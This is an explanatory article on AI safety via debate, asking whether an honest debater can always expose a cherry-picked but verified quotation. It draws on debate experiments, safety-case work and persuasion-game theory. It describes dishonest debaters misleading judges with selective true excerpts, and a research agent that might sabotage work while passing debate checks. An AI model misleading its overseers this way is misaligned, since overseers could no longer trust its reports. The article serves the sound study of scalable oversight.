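# Can an Honest AI Debater Always Expose a Cherry-Picked Quotation by Supplying Context?

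## How does a debate over an unseen document work, and what makes a quotation cherry-picked?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdicts to train the systems or to check their answers. In one much-studied version, the question is about a long document that both debaters can read. The judge sees only the passages of it that they quote, and software checks that each quotation matches the document word for word.

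An accurate quotation can still mislead, because a debater chooses where it starts and stops and which passages to leave out. Ideally, the opponent could always correct the false impression by quoting more of the text. That is plausible when a sentence has been cut off halfway, but much less obvious when the claim is about the document as a whole.

### The debate game

Developers train many current models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the outputs they preferred. RLHF works only as well as people can tell a right answer from one that merely looks right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest cases, the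 answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find without help. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, so each system needs a chance to reply to the other, which leads to a debate. The general problem of how "a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system", as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) puts it, is usually called scalable oversight.

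Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge may think the question is settled. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters have picked out the one consideration that decides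 the answer.

In training, the two debaters are usually copies of one model, which debates itself many times and learns to make whatever statements win. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the winning statements would be honest ones. After training, a developer can take the model's answer without running a debate.

In the original game, each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, however, researchers take a question whose answer they know and make one debater argue for the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other for an incorrect one (the dishonest debater). These names describe only the assignment, so an honest debater can still say something false. Irving and colleagues justify forcing one side to lie by arguing that if the honest side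 beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well should end up honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the results of experiments since then as mixed, with gains in some settings and no effect in others.

### Showing the judge a small part of something large

The judge of the holiday debate can follow it without looking anything up, but many questions come with more material than any judge could take in. Irving and colleagues mention a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky and, at the extreme, the whole internet. They propose letting the debaters reveal small parts of the material in their statements, such as a region of the photograph or a piece of a web page.

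The one condition on the debate is that whatever the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. Without it, two debaters could argue indefinitely over whether a coin landed heads, and a judge who never saw the coin would learn nothing from them. Their claims must eventually rest on something the judge can trust.

OpenAI's web page *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes a game for human players in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters may lie in anything they say, but each may also reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be true. Irving and colleagues suggested playing the same game with Wikipedia pages and a limit of one revealed word.

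They also recognised that true fragments can mislead. In their test, the hidden material was an image of a handwritten digit, the judge was an image classifier, and the debaters took turns revealing pixels. In OpenAI's worked example, the hidden digit is a 5. The dishonest debater claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater responds with pixels from the top right, where most 6s have none. Every pixel is genuine, and the second set corrects the impression left by the first. When the debaters revealed six pixels in total, the honest side won about eight games in nine.

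### Verified quotations and the quotation budget

Later researchers replaced the image with a text, usually a science-fiction story from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Fiction works well because a judge cannot answer from general knowledge. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. Writers argued for an answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts of at most 250 characters. Judges had 90 seconds with the whole passage and could click an excerpt to see it in the text, so they had some time, though not much, to look for missing context themselves.

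In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could read only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted, which were highlighted in yellow to show that they were verbatim. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could show the judge at most about 1.8 percent of an average story in a round. The researchers wanted to know whether debate helps a judge who has little time and attention. If a debate could run forever, the debaters could reveal the entire story and the judge would no longer need them, so each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

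A limit of this kind, per turn or over the whole debate, is a quotation budget. It can take other forms. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, capped each argument at 150 words for three rounds, so a debater who quoted more had less room to argue. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, set no limit. He monitored how much of the passage the debaters quoted during training and was ready to penalise an increase, but the amount stayed roughly constant.

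In the system of Khan and colleagues, a debater marks each quotation, and a program searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Radhakrishnan's check was strict enough that a quotation with an innocent copying error counted as unverified. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave both debaters and judges a tool that confirms whether a passage is in the article.

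Khan and colleagues think something like this is indispensable because, without it, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its own answer is correct, and the judge couldn't find out. Exact quotations are also easier for people to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), which compared ways of citing sources in AI-written answers, annotators took over 40 percent longer to check a sentence against its source when the system had paraphrased the quotation in it.

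To find out what the opponent contributes to a debate, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. This consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but there is no opponent to contradict what the consultant says. To keep the comparison fair, the consultant gets twice as much text and quotation as a debater. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person has to rate the output of a system that may be telling them whatever sounds right. Consultancy is deliberately harsh, and a model in ordinary use would presumably give the wrong answer less than half the time.

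Consultancy also shows that a verified quotation can hide contrary evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the cases that human judges got wrong and found that dishonest consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or whether none existed.

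### What the check leaves open

A successful match shows only that the quoted words appear in the document in that order. The quotation may still be unrepresentative of the document, leave a thought incomplete, or have no bearing on the question. A program that ignores punctuation will even accept a quotation that has lost its question mark, or the speech marks that showed a character was talking. And since any stretch of text can match, a quotation may stop in the middle of a sentence.

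A cherry-picked quotation is a verified quotation that leads the judge to a belief the whole document does not support. Because the definition depends on the belief the quotation produces, the same sentence can be cherry-picked in a debate over one question and fair in a debate over another. The debater does not have to intend to mislead. Correcting text is other text from the same document that removes the false impression when the judge reads it together with the quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) saw the problem in GopherCite, their question-answering system, which had to support its answers with verbatim quotations. They suggested that an opponent, as in debate, could expose a misleading quotation by presenting other quotations.

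*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange that shows how a debater is meant to answer a cherry-picked quotation. An alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's machine as worrying that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and concludes that the masters are probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer answers with one more excerpt, in which the machine explains that its masters merely wish to question and examine the captives.

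Some cases are less convenient. Suppose the document is a long inspection report on an old bridge, the question is whether the bridge is in good condition, and the correct answer is no. A dishonest debater could use accurate quotations from the report to mislead in at least four ways.

The crudest way to cherry-pick a quotation is to cut off a qualification. If a report reads "The bridge is safe for traffic, provided lorries stay off it", the dishonest debater stops quoting at the comma. The honest debater can correct this by quoting the next five words. These words are local context, meaning correcting text next to the quotation, and local context is usually enough when a qualification has been cut off.

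The debater can also pass off a speaker's view as the author's. The report does contain the words "The cracks are cosmetic", but as the opinion of a contractor whom the inspectors later contradict. Here too the opponent can often correct the impression by quoting a little more, because the words that identify the speaker tend to be nearby, but those words may not be enough. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave this as the company's slogan. The quotation included the word "slogan", yet the raters still marked the answer as plausible and supported, although their comments suggest they knew it was not true.

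In fiction, the judge may also know which character is speaking but not whether that character speaks for anyone else. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reproduces a debate about why a family is travelling through space. One debater quotes the grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars as proof that the family is after money. The other, which has based its case on a different relative's wish for more babies, calls this a personal grievance. Each accuses the other of misreading one character, and checking that the quotations appear in the story can't settle which debater is right.

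A third way to cherry-pick is to quote an early statement that the author later withdraws. On page 4 the inspectors write "We found no corrosion in the cables", and on page 80, after a second visit, they retract it. The retraction is a single sentence, but it is too far from the quotation for the judge to find it by reading the next paragraph. The honest debater has to know the whole document, as AI debaters in these experiments generally do, and the judge has to see which statement came later. Michael and colleagues' interface would help the judge see this, because it lists the quotations in the order they appear in the story.

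The fourth is to present an untypical passage as typical. "Span 7 shows no rust" is true and complete, and the inspectors stand by it, but the other 39 spans are rusting. The text next to the sentence doesn't reveal this. Correcting the impression takes spread context, which is text scattered over many parts of the document, unless the inspectors happen to have written a sentence that sums up all forty spans. Menick and colleagues noticed a related problem, that a brief quotation cannot establish a statistical claim, such as what share of Wikipedia's articles on plants contain the word "foam". Quoting the entries for all 39 rusting spans, at fifty characters each, would fill eight turns of the allowance that Michael and colleagues gave their debaters, whose debates averaged fewer than three rounds. The honest debater could quote a handful instead, but the dishonest debater could reply that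 those are cherry-picked.

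## Why might quoting the surrounding text always be enough?

The hope that an opponent can correct any cherry-picked quotation, even one like the sentence about span 7, comes from Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They add that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. For quotations, the claim would be that creating a false impression with accurate excerpts is harder than correcting it with more of them.

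*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* suggests that an opponent could answer misleading quotations with others. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a system that answered questions using references it had collected from the web. Its training rewarded it for picking references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly, and the paper proposes debate as one remedy. Both papers say only that an opponent could help. The argument that correction always works is a reconstruction based on Irving and colleagues' claim and the rule that quotations must match the document.

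It is fairly plausible that quoting the surrounding text is always enough. Unlike a debater who invents facts, one who cherry-picks is limited to sentences that someone else wrote, usually for another purpose. The opponent can see exactly where each quotation came from, and whatever the debater left out is still in the document for the opponent to quote.

### A quotation that a little context corrects

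Suppose the bridge inspectors' report contains this passage:

> The deck carried the full test load without moving. That was in August. In January the same load shifted it by 40 millimetres, and we advise closing the bridge every winter until the bearings are replaced.

The question is whether the inspectors think the bridge can safely stay open all year, and the correct answer is no. The dishonest debater quotes the first sentence, which is 51 characters long, and argues that a bridge that doesn't move under a full load needs no restrictions. The software finds the sentence in the report and labels it verified.

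Under the limits that Michael and colleagues used, the honest debater now has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotation. It quotes the other two sentences, which use 153 characters, and has 597 left to explain that the inspectors repeated their summer test in winter and got a different result. The whole passage is 205 characters long, so the honest debater could also have quoted all of it to show the judge the first sentence in context.

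The dishonest debater can try several replies. It can quote another accurate sentence, perhaps that the railings are sound, but this has no bearing on what happens in January. It can say it only meant that the bridge passed the August test, which is true but no longer supports its answer. It can also search the report for a passage where the inspectors withdraw their advice, but if they had withdrawn it, the correct answer would have been yes.

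The correction is three times as long as the quotation but still fits easily. It is convincing because the inspectors answer the question themselves, right next to the sentence the dishonest debater quoted, and because the words "the same load" connect the two tests.

### Six premises

For this to work with every cherry-picked quotation, six things have to be true:

1. The document contains correcting text.
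2. The honest debater can find it.
3. It fits within the quotation budget.
4. The honest debater gets a turn in which to show it.
5. The dishonest debater can't escape by reinterpreting the quotation.
6. The judge reads the reply and gives it the right weight.

A document may contain no text that corrects a cherry-picked quotation. By definition, such a quotation suggests something the whole document doesn't support, but a document can fail to support a belief simply by not mentioning the matter. Menick and colleagues ran into this with the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings". Unless some page states that the drink doesn't give people wings, a system that has to quote its evidence has nothing to quote against the slogan. Debate can get around some of these cases. To prove with quotations that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a debater would have to go through the occupations of all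 the presidents. In a debate, it can make the claim and leave the opponent to quote a counterexample. If the opponent can't, the judge has some reason to believe the claim.

The honest debater has the whole document and can start its search next to the quotation. Irving and colleagues assume that the two debaters are about equally strong, which is easy to arrange when they are copies of one model. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. However, the human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues didn't always find what they needed. About two dozen of their debates ended in the wrong verdict, and in 46 percent of these the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story.

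A debater can support more claims than its quotation budget would cover, because it doesn't have to quote evidence for all of them. In the cat-or-dog game, each debater can reveal only one pixel, but Irving and colleagues argue that this hardly matters. If one debater lies about the colour of a pixel, the other can reveal that pixel and win. A debater who doesn't reveal it is in effect admitting that the claim is true. The debates that Michael and colleagues ran are consistent with this argument. Human consultants, who had no opponent, quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, while two human debaters together quoted 362. The researchers think this is because the judge can believe a claim without a quotation if the opponent fails to refute it.

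Whether the honest debater gets to reply depends on the rules. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds, so nobody could answer a quotation that first appeared in the third. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. In 25 percent of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side had responded to the other. Requiring at least two rounds would give each side a chance to respond.

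A correction achieves little if the dishonest debater can change what it was claiming. Irving and colleagues ran their digit experiment with and without requiring the dishonest debater to name a wrong digit at the start. Without that requirement, the dishonest debater won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell from 88.9 to 74.4 percent. Claims in ordinary language are harder to pin down than digits. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters arguing about physics would claim to have meant whatever was most convenient at the time.

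Lastly, the judge has to notice the correction and act on it. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest and would never mislead them, so a debater caught misleading should lose. Under this rule, the judge only needs to recognise one exposed quotation rather than weigh everything both sides have said. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish lies so heavily, but the judges usually did so anyway. In 38 percent of the debates where their judges reached the wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater.

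### The argument in one line

The argument has a compact form. For every misleading set of excerpts E, there is a reply R of at most k characters after which the judge reaches the correct answer, whatever the dishonest debater quotes next. If E′ stands for those later quotations and J for the judge's verdict, this becomes:

∀E ∃R with |R| ≤ k, ∀E′: J(E, R, E′) = the correct answer

Because R comes after E, the honest debater can tailor its reply to the quotation and doesn't need one reply that works against every possible quotation. But R comes before E′, so it has to survive anything the dishonest debater can find afterwards. The formula means only that a good reply exists. A debater may fail to find it, and in an obfuscated argument neither side can locate the flaw.

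Theoretical work on debate uses the same pattern of moves and replies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their methods, the first debater writes out every step of a long computation, and the second points to a single step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the computation has a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed operation and 3 to check it.

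This is encouraging, because a tiny budget can be enough for an enormous problem. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, who find any error without effort, and each step of the computation has an exact rule for checking it. There is no such rule for deciding whether a passage gives a fair picture of a report. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) does model human judgement, but as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each question. The aim is to ask it as few questions as possible, rather than to make its answers more accurate.

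### Three meanings of "always"

If "always" means "always in principle", with no limit on k, the argument is trivially true, because the honest debater can show the judge the entire document. But with the 500 characters of quotation per round that Michael and colleagues allowed, two debaters would need 56 rounds to quote an average story in full. The human debates revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average.

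The formula means that the best possible honest debater could always correct a misleading quotation within k characters, so a single quotation without a short enough correction would refute it. It may well be true for some documents and questions and false for others. In the bridge example, it is true for the August sentence with a limit of 250 characters, but with a limit of 15 the honest debater couldn't even quote "That was in August."

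"Always in practice" is a claim about real models and real judges, so it is true only if the debater also finds the correcting text and the judge pays attention. Small failure rates add up. If each of the six premises held in 95 percent of debates, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 74 percent.

A less ambitious goal than winning the debate might be enough for some purposes. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, Bowman (2023) wants judges to settle on an answer only when they have a fully satisfactory reason to believe it, and otherwise to stay at 50-50. With a judge like that, the honest debater can at least prevent a wrong verdict. The 19 characters of "That was in August." don't show that the bridge is unsafe in winter, but they might stop such a judge from concluding that it is safe all year.

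### Why debaters might stop cherry-picking

If opponents reliably expose cherry-picked quotations, debaters should eventually stop using them. Michael and colleagues argue that training models to win debates discourages them from making claims that an opponent can convincingly refute. Irving and colleagues would strengthen this deterrent by telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question goes unanswered.

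The deterrent can work even if exposure isn't certain. Suppose two copies of a model both defend the correct answer, and each wins half the time. If one copy switches to a wrong answer supported by a cherry-picked quotation, it loses if its opponent exposes the quotation and wins otherwise. Switching therefore improves its chance of winning only if opponents expose fewer than half of such quotations.

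This reasoning depends on debaters being free to choose their answers. A debater assigned a wrong answer, as in most experiments, can't switch to the right one, so cherry-picking may be its best chance of winning even if the opponent usually exposes it. Such experiments can test whether correction works, but they provide little evidence about whether a model free to choose its answer would stop cherry-picking.

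Deterrence could also undermine itself. Irving and colleagues worry that once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to point out lies, and one of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training a model against its own earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles, but the researchers don't consider this a guarantee.

### What a safety case needs

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works. The case rests on four claims:

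- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become significantly less honest during use.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The argument about quotations supports the claim that good play implies honesty. If cherry-picking won debates, an agent could play very well and still mislead people. To defend this claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each line of debate. Running it would take far too much computation, but a real debate follows just one of these lines and should reach the same verdict.

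Those verdicts are only as good as the human judgements behind them, so the safety case requires human judgements with bounded systematic error. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit consistent ones. If judges tended to believe a vivid quotation over a dull correction, for example, training would favour vivid quotations. Bowman worries that people may have blind spots that practice can't remove. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

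Even a good judge can only answer the question under debate. Before anyone uses the agent's finished research paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative. Suppose the paper accurately describes three successful experiments and leaves out nine failures. It contains no untrue claims and may well be informative. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these debates might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading. They think that debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would reduce this risk somewhat, but that other methods might be necessary. *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up post, describes a more general version of the problem. Many outputs may count as honest, and a misaligned system could, over time, exploit its freedom to choose among them. The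 post proposes another zero-sum game to prevent this.

The safety case can tolerate some failures because it assumes a low-stakes setting. Paul Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines this as one where people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a setting, one misleading paper does limited damage, and the developers can correct the tendency that produced it before anything irreversible happens.

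Buhl and colleagues assume that serious sabotage would take a minimum number of bad actions, and they pessimistically treat every error as a deliberate step towards it. Suppose sabotage would take 100 bad actions, and the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run, of which 1 percent are bad. It would take only about 20 bad actions in that run. Over ten runs it would take about 200, which would be enough if the runs could build on each other. The company therefore resets the datacentre after every run to make coordination harder. The reasoning fails in a high-stakes setting, where even a few errors could cause great harm.

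The safety case doesn't need honest debaters to expose every cherry-picked quotation, but they must rarely fail on the ones that trained opponents actually choose. If honest debaters could correct 99 out of every 100 possible cherry-picked quotations, a debater trained to win would still have reason to look for the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues would accept a paper only if it passed several debates, which helps when a judge misses something by chance, but a kind of misleading quotation that judges never see through would pass every time.

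## What does theory say when both sides may show only true fragments?

A debater trained to win will look for a misleading quotation that its opponent can't correct. Whether one exists depends partly on the rules of the debate, and economists were analysing similar rules three decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In what they call a persuasion game, someone with a stake in a decision has hard evidence, such as audited accounts or medical records, and can withhold any of it from the decision-maker but can't forge it. A debater with verified quotations is in roughly the same position.

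### When rivals bring out the truth

A sceptical decision maker sometimes doesn't need a second party. Suppose an inspector has graded a used car from 1 to 5, and the seller can show the buyer the certificate or withhold it. A seller with a 5 would show it, so a buyer who sees no certificate can conclude that the grade is 4 at best. But then a seller with a 4 would also do better to show it, and by the same reasoning so would a seller with a 3 or a 2. Only a seller with a 1 would withhold the certificate, so a buyer who doesn't see one can conclude that the grade is 1.

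This works because the buyer knows that the certificate exists and what the seller wants. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is this well informed and thinks strategically, but that it doesn't generally suffice when either condition fails. The judge of a debate over an unseen document knows what both debaters want but not what the document contains. If neither debater quotes a sentence about the bridge's cables, the reason may be that the inspectors never looked at them.

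Such a judge can still do well if the debaters want opposite things. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for background knowledge and strategic thinking. Milgrom and Roberts also pointed out, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note in *Competition in Persuasion*, that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the decision maker to know it. In a debate between a correct and an incorrect answer, the honest debater always does. The reasoning goes like this:

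1. Suppose that both debaters have finished and the judge believes something false that affects the verdict.
2. The game is zero-sum, so the false belief helps one debater and hurts the other.
3. The debater it hurts has evidence that would correct the belief, and is free to show it.
4. Showing it would have improved that debater's result, so staying silent was a mistake.
5. If neither debater makes mistakes, no such false belief survives.

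The judge never has to guess what anyone is hiding. This argument is about as close as the economics comes to proving that an honest debater can always supply the missing context, but its third step assumes most of the six premises: that the correcting evidence exists, that the debater has it, that there is time and space to show it, and that the judge can understand it. Milgrom and Roberts instead examine how much the judge must know and how suspicious the judge must be.

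In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), Lipman and Seppi ask how much of this evidence the argument needs. In their games, the parties speak in turn and can prove only some of what they say. The decision maker may know little about them except that they want different decisions. Lipman and Seppi found that rules of inference can still lead to the correct conclusion with "surprisingly little provability", because someone always has an incentive to correct a mistaken inference. They had already shown in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992) that very limited proof can be enough to reveal all the information, and listed trials, lobbying and political debates among the situations they had in mind.

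The rule of inference is roughly to believe a party unless its opponent refutes the claim. Evidence then only has to rule out the false claims that somebody might make, which is much easier than establishing the truth. For the bridge on which every span except number 7 is rusting, the rule lets the honest debater state this instead of quoting 39 entries. If the statement were false, the dishonest debater could refute it with a single entry about another sound span. Because it is true, no such entry exists. The dishonest debater also gains nothing by complaining that the honest debater's examples are cherry-picked, because a judge who follows the rule will want to see a counterexample.

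So a small quotation budget can be enough if debaters can make claims beyond what they quote and the judge follows the rule. Lipman and Seppi study how much proof the debaters need, assuming that they know the relevant facts and that the judge recognises a refutation.

These results can change when showing evidence carries a penalty. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that under some conditions each party then reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and that an additional party can leave the decision maker worse off. A character limit isn't quite a penalty, but a debater who gives up room for argument to quote faces a similar choice.

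### Five facts and time to hear two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied debates in which the listener can take in only a fixed amount of evidence. Their model has five aspects, each independently and equally likely to support either side, which gives 32 equally likely states. The right decision is the one that most aspects support. Both debaters know which side each aspect supports, but the listener does not. A debater can show the listener an aspect that supports its own side, but cannot lie about it.

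If the listener could hear three aspects, there would be no problem. The listener could ask one debater to show three in its favour and rule for that debater if it managed to. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two. The listener fixes a persuasion rule in advance, which determines who wins after every possible combination of arguments, and the debaters then play as well as they can under it. These are the fewest mistakes that any rule can achieve:

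| Form of debate | Mistakes in 32 states | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One debater shows two aspects | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both debaters show one at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| One debater shows one, then the other replies | 3 | 9.4% |

With a single speaker, the obvious rule is to accept any two favourable aspects. This leads to ten mistakes, one for every state in which the speaker has exactly two. The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires the speaker to show two from the same group. A speaker with three favourable aspects can always do this, because at least two of them must be in the same group. A speaker with exactly two can do it in only four of the ten cases.

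Simultaneous debate does worse than a single speaker because neither debater can choose its evidence in response to what the other has shown. Under the rule that Glazer and Rubinstein use to get five mistakes, the result in ten of the 32 states is effectively a coin toss.

In a sequential debate, one of the best rules looks like this:

| The first debater shows | The second debater wins only by showing |
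|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or aspect 4 |

The first debater can win by showing aspect 1 if aspect 2 also supports it, because its opponent then has no valid reply. It can also win by showing aspect 3 if it has aspect 4. To win by opening with any other aspect, it needs two particular further aspects. The rule gives the wrong result in three states. The first debater wins with a minority of the aspects if it has only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4. If it has only 1, 3 and 5, it loses despite having a majority, because its opponent can answer every opening.

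Every rule produces at least three mistakes. The first debater should win in all ten states where it has a bare majority of three aspects, but it has only five possible openings. If each opening wins only when three particular aspects favor the debater, the five openings cover at most five of these states, leaving at least five mistakes. An opening that depends on two aspects covers three of the ten states, but it also wins when the debater has those two aspects and no others, which is a mistake. A rule with one such opening produces at least four mistakes. A rule with two produces at least three, and so does a rule with three or more, because each such opening adds a mistake of its own. An opening that wins outright, with no valid reply, would produce five mistakes.

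The mistakes in this model occur even though nobody lies or plays badly. They occur because the debater has only five possible openings, too few for the listener to identify which of ten majorities the debater has.

### Why a reply's strength depends on what it answers

In the table, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a valid reply to the other, even though all five aspects carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such pairs. There are ten pairs of aspects, and an optimal rule allows at most eight valid replies, so in some pairs neither aspect can answer the other.

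This makes sense once the listener considers what a debater could have shown instead. Under the rule in the table, the proper reply to aspect 1 is aspect 2, so a debater who replies with aspect 3 effectively admits that aspect 2 supports the other side. In a later expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein check whether the listener would want to abandon the rule after this exchange. The listener has no reason to, because most aspects support the first debater in three of the four states consistent with it.

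Ordinary people seem to reason along these lines. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with evidence of improvement in one of four cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21 percent chose any one of the others. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of another group chose Brussels. In a dispute about television schedules, 69 percent thought Wednesday's programmes made a better reply to Tuesday's than Thursday's did. About two thirds of students would answer praise for the musician on the far left of a band by criticising the one next to him rather than the one fourth from the left.

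A judge with this habit may prefer local context to an equally good passage from elsewhere in the document. If one debater quotes page 4 and the other replies from page 80, the judge may suspect that pages 5 to 79 contain nothing to support the reply. That suspicion would be reasonable when the evidence is of equal weight, but it could mislead the judge if page 80 contains a retraction.

Debate's advantage over a single speaker also depends on whether the listener can follow a rather arbitrary table. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a simpler rule that people could put into words, under which a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group leads to only four.

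Both problems disappear if the debaters can do more than show favourable evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which the first debater names three aspects that it says support it, and the second wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. The listener sees at most one piece of evidence and never makes a mistake. Here, as with the 39 rusting spans, the debater claims much more than it shows evidence for and leaves the opponent to refute it.

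The judge also makes no mistakes if a debater may show an aspect that counts against itself. The first debater then has ten possible openings instead of five, one for each bare majority, and Glazer and Rubinstein construct a rule that matches each opening to a majority. An honest debater might therefore sometimes benefit from quoting a passage that favours its opponent, but only if the judge knows how to interpret the concession.

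Glazer and Rubinstein assume that both debaters know everything relevant and that the listener applies the persuasion rule without error. They use their model to test the effects of a tight budget and a chance to reply.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply a similar analysis to AI debate. In their "feature debate", the world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters are asked for the value of some function f of these features. This value also lies between 0 and 1, so 1 could mean yes and 0 no. Both debaters see the whole world, and each gives a number as its answer. They then take turns revealing features, one each per round. After N rounds, the judge has seen 2N features and forms an expectation of f. The debater whose answer is closer to this expectation does better.

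Debaters can reveal only true values, on the grounds that an opponent could point out a false one and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for all possible worlds and updates them flawlessly, except that it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. It therefore learns nothing from what a debater chose not to show, unlike the buyer, who knows what it means when a seller shows nothing.

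Under these rules, a debater's best answer is the one it can expect the judge to end up believing. If f depends on at most N features, that answer is the true one, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If f depends on N + 1 features, then for some questions the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible, and for others the average error is ½.

Kovařík and Carey construct these failures from three kinds of question. Some questions are unfair because one answer takes far more evidence to support than the other. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge meets all of eleven conditions. It does, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater can show that ten conditions hold, and its opponent only has to avoid revealing the eleventh. A judge who initially thought each condition very unlikely to hold will still expect the last one to fail.

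Other debates are unstable, with the outcome open until the end. Suppose the question is whether the number of rusting spans is odd. If each span is as likely to be rusting as not, the judge stays at 50 percent until the last span is known. If the judge thinks rust is rare, then after each rusting span is revealed, the judge is confident that there are no more. The judge therefore switches between odd and even each time, and whoever speaks last can win.

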